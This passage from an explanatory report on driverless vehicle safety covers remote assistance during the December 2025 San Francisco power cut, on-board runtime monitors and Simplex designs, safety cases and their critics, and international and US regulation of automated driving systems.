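Engineers also have to decide how much an answer should count. Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus's signals are active at 80%, and agents get such questions wrong 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

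(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A car that treats the remote agent's answer as final drives past the bus with a one in six chance of breaking the law with children present. Treating the answer as another uncertain reading would lead the car to stay where it is or send the question to a second agent.

The 5% is also likely to be optimistic in the cases that matter. The agent sees through the car's cameras, so glare or a lorry that hides the lights from the software also hides them from the agent. Cars also send requests about difficult scenes, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs fail together on difficult inputs. A person has different knowledge from the software, which helps with an odd object or a strange road layout but does little for a blurred image.

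### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had no notable trouble with unlit traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

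Waits for remote assistance can grow suddenly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 180, the backlog grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request joins a queue of 400 and waits nearly three minutes. Waymo's actual rates are not public, but the pattern fits an afternoon without notable trouble followed by an hour in which the service broke down. Staffing for average demand works when requests are independent, but a power cut causes many cars to request help at once.

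Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later reported at least 63 retrievals. Its summary also lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, not cars. Waymo cautions that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the outage, Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

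The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on them in total, mostly on hold.

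Three incidents affected the fire department directly:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.
- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire engine or other unit on its way to a building fire reported at 5:32 p.m. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes later.

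Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The car at the substation also seems inconsistent with Waymo's description of the early afternoon, although it may not have been there because of dark signals. Neither set of numbers measures the disruption well. Waymo's count of stops includes harmless waits in traffic, and the city says its staff recorded only part of what happened because they had more urgent work. Most of the city's reports are from between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which had ended new trips but could not by itself clear cars that were already stuck.

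Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because Waymo's engineers had chosen to have cars wait for confirmation at some dark signals, a precaution that Waymo says dates from its early deployment. Smith noticed that robotaxis were also blocking each other, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars in a particular order, which an agent who answers one car at a time cannot see.

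The city had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. In a known blackout, a signal that looks dark almost certainly has no power, so the car needs less confirmation than on an ordinary day, when the signal may be lit but hidden. Marking a region helps only in power cuts, and somebody has to identify the power cut first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests, but in an earthquake the links might fail as well, and extra agents couldn't help a car they couldn't reach.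 Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle that case.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the company would not tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had no figure for the extra staff it had hired for surges.

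### Safeguard or hidden dependence

The companies argue that a car should request help when it is uncertain, because stopping to get help with roadworks is safer than guessing and delays the car by only a few seconds. Waymo adds that its cars send some requests even when they could confidently proceed. Remote staff also supply knowledge that is hard to train into a network, such as what a hand-written sign means. Waymo also argues that a bad suggestion should do no harm, because the automated driving system can reject it.

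Markey's office replies that the Austin case casts doubt on the last claim, which it does, but only for some kinds of advice. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the conflict and the ADS has good reason to refuse. If an agent says that a bus's signals are off, the car has little evidence to check the answer against, which is why it requested help. Refusal therefore protects better against collisions than against mistakes about rules and meaning, which account for most of Waymo's documented failures.

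Markey's report infers that the cars rely on remote staff because they pull over when the link fails. A car that can reach a safe stop alone does not need those staff to avoid a crash, but it may need them to finish a trip, and in December the stops themselves became the hazard. Waymo's letter says the ADS settles most questions before an agent replies, while its filing on the outage says that cars at dark signals wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Both can be true if cars have to wait for an agent on only a minority of requests, which an overall rate would not reveal.

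Even remote staff who answer correctly can't always move the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way at the March 2026 shooting in Austin. When a car is in the way, the routine for San Francisco's fire crews is to try hand signals, then the car's intercom, and then ask the company to release the controls. Police and firefighters now do part of the work that the operator used to do, and the fleet companies don't pay them for it.

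### Data that would settle it

The request rate, which Markey's office most wanted, would be ambiguous on its own. A fleet may send few requests because its software is either capable or overconfident. It would be more useful to know, for each type of request, how often the car waited for the answer, how often the answer changed what the car did, and how often a later review found the answer wrong. Waymo already samples its agents' work for correctness, so it should have at least some of this data.

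Even a small error rate would deserve attention. If reviewers checked 1,000 answers about traffic rules and found no mistakes, the 3/n bound would put the error rate below 0.3%. Waymo reported 400,000 weekly trips in February. If there were one such question for every ten trips, there could still be up to 120 wrong answers a week.

Two tests could measure what remote staff contribute. Engineers could replay recorded requests in simulation without the remote agent's answer and see whether the car would have waited, proceeded safely or made a mistake. They could also give the ADS deliberately wrong answers and count how many it rejects, with separate counts for unsafe paths and for false statements about signals and signs. Waymo says it checks in every software release that its cars reject unsafe paths, but it hasn't published the results. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's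 remote programme against an industry best practice, but the audit is evidence about training and procedures more than about how often agents are wrong.

The longest waits, and the length and location of each stop, are more useful than the average wait for judging how remote assistance handles surges. The California Public Utilities Commission used to collect counts of collisions and citations from robotaxi companies, but no detailed information on stops. Companies now report stops of two minutes or more to the commission every quarter, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its data. Waymo did disclose that it had 1,593 such stops in December, but not their locations or durations, so San Francisco's emergency planners still can't distinguish stops that blocked a fire station from those that delayed no one.

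## On-board monitors and safety cases

A remote agent needs several seconds to answer a question, and the car's software sends one only if it detects that the car needs help. The car has to handle on board any problem that develops faster than that or that the software fails to detect. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate on-board check that can restrict or override the main system while the car is driving. To justify their confidence in the monitor and the rest of the car, they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

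### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can't fully verify a large neural network, but they can verify a small program that compares a few numbers and applies the brakes. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, relies on this difference. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running.

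The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. A taxi's learned software has to carry a passenger across a city, while the backup may only have to stop the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, since the backup only needs to maintain or restore safety.

A monitor has to switch to the backup controller while a safe outcome is still reachable. If it waits until the car is in danger, the backup may no longer be able to help. Engineers work out in advance from which combinations of speed, position and distance the backup is certain to recover, and the learned controller stays in charge only within that region. If they can certify only a small region, the monitor will often intervene when the car is in no danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime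 Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to enlarge the region for mobile robots by recalculating it for current conditions and choosing between several backup controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

### A speed limit that depends on visibility

A car's stopping distance d depends on its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking rate a:

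d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it travels 15 m before the brakes act and another 75 m while braking, 90 m in all. If fog cuts reliable sensing to 60 m, the car could hit something before it had room to stop. Setting d to 60 gives the highest safe speed:

60 = 0.5v + v² ÷ 12, so v = 24 m/s

The monitor must therefore limit the car to 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. This doesn't require scene understanding, and an engineer can check the monitor's arithmetic by hand.

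The inputs are harder to check. Roads are often wet in fog, and if the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 84 m to stop from 24 m/s and would hit a stationary obstacle 60 m away at about 14 m/s. The limit should have been 20 m/s. The formula also assumes the obstacle is standing still, but two cars approaching each other at 24 m/s need 120 m between them to stop.

The monitor also has to act early. If a car doing 30 m/s enters a fog bank and its sensing range suddenly drops to 60 m, it would hit an obstacle at the edge of that range at about 19 m/s, even with immediate full braking. The monitor has to start slowing the car while the range is still falling, or use a warning from a weather service or a car ahead.

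### A monitor tested in simulation

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, built a monitor of this kind for a simulated car. It uses a conventional lidar program that groups laser returns into objects without any learning. From the geometry of the laser beams, engineers can prove that the program finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least:

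kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With made-up values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 m for b, the program is certain to find an obstacle 0.8 m tall within 60 m, but one 0.3 m tall only within 10 m. This guaranteed range sets the car's maximum speed, so that speed depends largely on the smallest obstacle the car must stop for.

Bansal and colleagues imitated a missed obstacle by recording a learned driver's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each setup ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it harmlessly beside the lane.

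| Setup | Hit the obstacle in its lane | Finished the route with the obstacle beside its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With an earlier monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the new monitor | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both monitors prevented every collision, but the earlier one had no information about lanes, so it braked to a halt for nearby objects, even harmless ones. The new monitor gets lane boundaries from the learned software. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

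Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified learned output. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception to this rule preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. This condition is weaker than statistical independence. Both detections come from the same network and sensors, so low sun could cause errors in both at once. If the lane estimate then made an obstacle straight ahead appear to be in the neighbouring lane, the new monitor would release the throttle where the old one would have braked. They exclude this case from their guarantee and argue that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway.

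The guarantee also assumes that sensors never fail and that obstacles either stay still or move away from the car, so it wouldn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe. The proof matters more than the test runs because ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues sent the location of the missed obstacle back to a planner that could change its route. The planner finished 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop, which suggests that reporting a problem to the main software is often better than overriding it.

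### What a monitor can check

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British government's defence laboratory, divide monitors into three kinds. An environment monitor looks for conditions in which the learned component performs badly. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the component, for example by slightly altering the most influential parts of an image to see whether the label changes. A behaviour monitor compares the component's outputs with permitted limits. Uber's software in Tempe kept switching between labels that were each a permitted output, so a behaviour monitor that checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

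A monitor can detect sensor disagreement by comparing each reading with the world model's prediction. If only the forward cameras deviate, low sun may be dazzling them. If most sensors deviate together, something has probably changed on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time. They doubt that real sensors would be independent, because all of them might fail to identify an object that was missing from the training data. Comparing lidar with inertial sensors exposed spoofing in earlier tests, but that comparison checked one physical quantity, the car's movement, which is much easier to cross-check than an object's identity.

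A monitor can easily detect that a car has left its operational design domain when an instrument can measure the limit directly. A map and a position fix show whether the car has left its permitted streets, and a photocell shows whether it is dark. Detecting other limits depends on the perception that the monitor is supposed to check. If a company excludes roadworks from the domain, the car has to recognise roadworks to detect that it has left the domain, and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise them.

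Unfamiliar inputs are even harder to detect, because the software has to estimate whether an image is similar enough to the training data. Unfamiliarity is also not the same as error. A detector may correctly identify a bus in an unusual colour, yet miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when a detector has missed people instead of when an image is unfamiliar. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision network. Training makes the two sets of features match when the detector has found everybody in an image and differ when it has missed somebody. The monitor rejects an image if they differ too much.

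The test used general photographs, not driving data. The researchers set the threshold on separate photographs so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of those in which the detector had found everyone. The table shows the percentage of people the detector found in the photographs each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 |
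| Three generic checks for unfamiliar inputs | 65.1 to 65.5 | 67.3 to 68.3 |
| Failure predictor | 84.5 | 71.4 |

The generic checks were barely better than no monitor. The failure predictor removed more than half of the misses in ordinary photographs but only about a sixth in bad weather, when a car would need it most. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image too, but its results for these images, which include drawings and tattoos, average 34%. These percentages also leave out the rejected images. A photo-sorting program can discard a rejected image, but a car still has to drive through the scene. Running a second large network also takes time, and Zimmermann and colleagues had not yet studied the delay.

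Checking for unfamiliar inputs is only part of on-board monitoring. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, also lists monitoring of sensor data, context, data flow, processing delays and the model's outputs.

### False alarms

In a car that processes 10 frames a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of frames would raise about one every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The consistency test for the obstacle at 40 m or 50 m would raise false alarms at the same rate if it ran on every frame with the 1% threshold. If a dangerous fault occurred once in 100 hours of driving, there would be about 36,000 false alarms for every real fault.

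Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking was a crude way of handling the same problem. A car at 43 mph travels about 19 m in that second.

A better approach is to require several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 28 hours per car, although a fleet of 3,000 cars would still have more than 100 such runs an hour. In practice, consecutive frames look similar, so an input that causes one false alarm tends to cause several in a row.

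Statistical methods for detecting a change handle the trade-off between false alarms and delay more systematically. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies them to the car's predictions of where other road users will go, which the software can check moments later against where they went. The monitor looks for a change in the pattern of prediction errors. Engineers judge it by its mean time to false alarm and its worst-case average delay in detecting a change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out that stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay.

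That delay lowers the car's safe speed. In the fog example, one extra second before the car reacts would reduce it from 24 m/s to about 19 m/s.

The number of false alarms a car can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Easing off the accelerator for a moment does little harm, so a monitor can trigger it on weak evidence, but an emergency stop on a freeway needs much stronger evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues list several levels of response, from a brief course correction through reduced speed to abandoning the trip, and they warn that monitors that intervene too readily can themselves make a system unsafe.

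### When stopping is not safe

The simplest backup is to stop the car, which is reasonable on a quiet street but unsafe on a level crossing, in a freeway lane or across the entrance to a fire station. During San Francisco's power cut, stopped cars were the hazard. But moving can be worse, as when a Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath.

Hard braking also endangers people behind. At 30 m/s, a following driver who brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds needs a gap of 45 m to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less. Braking gently at 2 m/s² gives following drivers more time, but the car then needs 225 m of clear road ahead, and it may not be able to tell whether the road is clear if its sensors are failing.

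A backup that pulls onto the shoulder avoids some of these problems, but it has to detect where the shoulder is and whether anybody is standing there. That requires more perception software, probably including learned components, so the backup is harder to verify and depends on much of the software engineers were trying not to trust. This seems to be the main limit on Simplex for road vehicles, since engineers can prove correct a backup that stops in the lane but would usually prefer one that pulls over.

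A monitor also enforces only what somebody has specified. The lidar monitor detects obstacles but doesn't classify them, so it would not have kept Waymo's cars from passing school buses when the road ahead was clear but the law required them to wait.

### One fragment of a safety case

Some laws now demand a safety case before a driverless vehicle can operate. "The car is safe" is too vague a claim for any test to support directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. Bloomfield and colleagues set out such cases as claims, arguments and evidence, and add "defeaters", which are specific reasons for doubt. The fog monitor could supply one small fragment:

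- Claim: in fog, the car can always stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane.
- Argument: the monitor measures how far the lidar can reliably detect a person and limits the car to a speed from which it can stop within that distance.
- Evidence: track tests show braking of at least 6 m/s² and a reaction time of at most 0.5 seconds, tests in a fog chamber confirm the measured range, and a formal proof shows that the monitor's code computes the limit correctly.
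- Doubt: the fog tests used pale mannequins, and a person in a dark, wet coat reflects less laser light.

The doubt weakens the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues call this an undercutting defeater. If the engineers repeated the test with the mannequin in a dark coat, they might find that the lidar detects it only at 40 m when the monitor reports a range of 60 m. That would be a rebutting defeater, because it gives a direct reason to think the claim is false. At 24 m/s, the car would travel 12 m before braking and hit a person detected at 40 m at about 15 m/s.

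The engineers could lower the limit to 19 m/s, add a sensor that doesn't depend on reflected laser light, or narrow the claim to roads closed to pedestrians. The written argument is useful because engineers can use it to find what has to change. With only a report that the fog tests passed, a reviewer would have had no reason to ask about the mannequin's clothing.

The lidar is used both to measure visibility and to detect the person, so one dirty window could impair both functions, a common-cause failure. Someone also has to justify the step from the separate pieces of evidence to the overall claim. The braking tests and the fog tests may each be sound, but if the track was dry, they don't show how the car stops in fog on a wet road.

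### What the standards require

Five documents guide most of this work on road vehicles, and they cover different sources of danger. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the fog monitor.

| Document | Current edition | What it requires | A matter it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Analysis of hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, with safeguards in proportion to the risk | The monitor's processor crashes |
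| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Identification and reduction of hazards that arise when nothing is broken, from the limits of the design or foreseeable misuse | A healthy lidar can't detect a dark coat at 60 m |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety-related properties for AI components, and an argument that they keep the risk reasonable | A network that estimates visibility has seen little freezing fog |
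| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | A safety case for the whole vehicle, including maintenance and other human contributions | Depot staff forget to clean the lidar |
| AMLAS, from the University of York | 2021 | Arguments and evidence for a learned component at each stage, from its requirements and data to its deployment | The test images came from the same foggy morning as the training images |

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), dates from a time when nearly every car had a driver. Molloy and McDermid note that car makers normally rate a hazard partly by how controllable it is. Without a driver, there is often nobody to control the hazard, so many hazards should move into a higher category. According to UL's company blog post *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a third edition with material on machine learning is not due until 2027.

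ISO 21448 fits most of the failures in the public record better, because the cars usually behaved as programmed. Under this standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They aim to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as possible, but the standard gives them no way to determine when they have found enough.

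ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. It focuses on machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, doesn't cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. Since February 2026, Serbia's standards catalogue has listed it as due for revision, although another national catalogue still lists it as published.

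UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, is the only standard of the four written specifically for vehicles without human supervision. Its first edition (2020) already required a safety case built on claims and supplied long lists of prompts to make engineers consider hazards they might otherwise forget. The third edition added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate for vehicles, so a company could follow it closely and still argue for a vehicle that a regulator considers too dangerous.

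York's AMLAS covers only a single learned component and gives the most specific guidance. Engineers first derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, then justify the data, the training, the testing and the way the component fits into the vehicle. Engineers who follow it could still miss a fault in how two components interact, like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall.

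### Whether safety cases work

Researchers can test a monitor by injecting the same fault into a simulated car with and without it. A safety case is much harder to test because nobody develops the same car twice, once with a case and once without. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a British professional network, acknowledged that its assurance objectives for autonomous systems had not been "proven through use" on a complete system.

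In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified the fire hazard but did not. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case was full of errors and that many of the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for decades. This example shows that a safety case can make people more confident in a system without making it safer, although one bad case doesn't discredit the method.

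The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases are inherently prone to confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. A developer with a launch date also has a commercial reason to do this. Leveson proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues also list personal bias among the possible reasons to doubt a safety case.

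Confidence in a safety case is also hard to quantify. A case may combine a formal proof, 200 fog tests and an expert's opinion, and no established method turns these into a probability that the main claim is true. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic and expect that people will often settle for a judgement such as "adequate". Such judgements may be unavoidable, but two reviewers can use the same word for very different levels of risk.

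Defeaters partly answer Leveson, since they make the search for weaknesses a required part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where outside experts proposed doubts about their templates. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim. Such challenges help only if the people raising them know the system well and can delay a launch.

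Independent review is the more familiar safeguard, and UL 4600 requires it. A reviewer from outside the project has less reason to want a particular answer. However, the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and its errors remained. Reviewers often see only the evidence the developer chose to collect, and the developer may be paying them. A reviewer who can demand a new test, such as the one with the dark coat, is considerably more useful than one who only comments on a finished document.

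The most promising reply is to keep testing the safety case after the vehicle is in service. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that show whether a claim in the case still holds. For the fog monitor, the car could record the distance at which its lidar first detected each pedestrian. If that distance was often shorter than the range the monitor had reported, the claim would be false, and the company could lower the speed limit before anybody was hurt. Such detections are far more common than crashes, so evidence builds up quickly.

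An indicator for school buses passed with the stop arm out could similarly have revealed Waymo's fault sooner than the company found it.

A car can't record what it never detects, though. A pedestrian the lidar missed altogether would not appear in the fog data, and a car that failed to recognise a stop arm would not count the bus. The most important indicators therefore need a second source, such as a different sensor, a person reviewing a sample of video, or the cameras on the school buses.

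## Public oversight of driverless road vehicles

A company can write a safety case and decide for itself that the argument is good enough. Whether and when a public authority must also agree depends on where the cars drive. Governments use three methods of oversight, often in combination.

In Europe, a manufacturer normally can't sell a type of vehicle until a national approval authority has reviewed the manufacturer's evidence and approved the vehicle. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, sells it, and answers to NHTSA if a defect appears later. California also requires an operating permit, which covers the driverless service as well as the car.

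| | Approval before sale | Self-certification | Operating permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | European Union, China | United States (federal) | California |
| What the company must show | This type of vehicle is safe enough | The vehicle meets federal standards, which don't test how an ADS drives | The company can run the service safely within stated conditions |
| To whom | An approval authority | Nobody beforehand | The state's DMV, plus its Public Utilities Commission for passenger service |
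| Who can stop a fleet | The authority, by withdrawing approval | NHTSA, by investigating and ordering a recall | The agency, by suspending the permit |

Withdrawing or restricting a company's permit is by far the fastest way to stop its fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permits in California 22 days after one of its taxis dragged a woman, and the state's DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after three of its cars entered a closure near Burlingame. NHTSA opened its investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in October 2025 and was still asking in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked. The cars stayed in service throughout. A software recall usually means an update and doesn't by itself take a car off the road.

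### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules are set out in two texts with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States, can build into their own law. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or anyone else.

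The manufacturer has to provide five things:

- A safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the ADS. Auditors check it, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are examining the organisation as well as the car, so they could ask who has the authority to delay a software release.
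- A safety case. An approval authority reviews it under Regulation No. 185 and a designated assessor may do so under the other text, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.
- Test results from simulation, a closed track and real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible, for instance by braking the same car on a wet track and in the simulation and comparing the distances.
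- Monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities on safety incidents and system failures.
- A recorder on the vehicle that stores safety-relevant data for investigators.

*ADS* (2026), on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a May 2026 amendment to the draft that proposed storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, where Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It would be less useful when a car waits behind a school bus, sends a query to a remote agent and then breaks the law without hitting anything.

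The rules contain few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. One advantage is that a developer can't tune its software to pass a known test. But the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer's competence, and under Regulation No. 185 other countries will accept the reviewer's decision. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval.

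Some of the wording of Regulation No. 185 also needs correcting. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements that have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. An official guide to interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027.

A second phase of drafting is meant to produce proposals by January 2029. Its topics include remote assistance, emergency and other priority vehicles, and "road safety agents", which presumably include police officers directing traffic. Waymo's cars have had trouble with all three. The existing rules already require an ADS to obey traffic law, but they lack detailed requirements on these topics.

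The drafters also plan to discuss end-to-end systems, in which a single network handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan pointed out that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the June vote but called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

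### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless too many countries object, not in roughly one month as UN News reported in June. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, shows that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July under a 1958 agreement. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one-fifth of the countries in that agreement object within six months of the notice. The notice still calls the text a draft and prints its number in square brackets, although UN working groups already refer to it as "UN Regulation No. 185".

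Even then, the regulation does not bind a country that has objected or has said it won't begin applying it on that date. The 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition among the countries that do apply the regulation, so an approval granted by one country's authority is valid in the others.

The second text comes under a 1998 agreement that works differently. The United States, China and Canada belong to this agreement but not the earlier one. A successful vote places the text on an official list of global regulations, and each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't do so notifies the forum in writing and explains why. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 therefore has no single date on which it takes effect on roads, and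 American support for it in June did not change American law.

The forum also amended about 90 older UN regulations so that they can apply to vehicles with an ADS, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

The European Union (EU) has approved driverless vehicles since 2022, but only in small series, which EU law has capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. At that rate, Waymo would need three years to register its current fleet of 4,488 as a single type. A separate EU text on type approval requires the manufacturer to pass performance tests and document that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk over its lifetime. EU lawmakers have since written that technical and regulatory progress makes large-scale deployment possible, and have cited automated valet parking as one application that is ready.

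### What American federal law requires

Federal law makes the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration responsible for the design and safety of vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. This division was clear when every vehicle had a human driver. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it.

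NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, the Standing General Order, needs periodic approval from the White House's budget office, which reviews federal demands for data. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval for another three years, with modified requirements. It said the changes would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. The request drew only fourteen public comments.

Many federal vehicle standards assume a human driver. The car brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 standards apply to new vehicle designs and where it might be hard to show that a vehicle with an automated driving system complies. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to revise standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lamps for vehicles without manual controls. Until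 the standards change, a company that wants to omit the controls must either argue that its design complies anyway or apply for an exemption, which the law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year.

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Under self-certification, Tesla makes the first judgement about whether the car complies with federal safety standards. NHTSA can ask for the basis of that judgement, but it doesn't approve cars in advance. The standards cover such things as brakes, lights and crash protection, so compliance would be little evidence that the Cybercab drives well.

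Federal rules require the driver of a broken-down truck to put warning devices on the road, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The government refused, the companies sued, and a settlement in October 2025 gave Aurora alone a waiver that must be renewed every three months.

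NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. The guidance will be voluntary and may include chapters on roadworks, emergency responders, remote assistance and safety cases.

### California's permits

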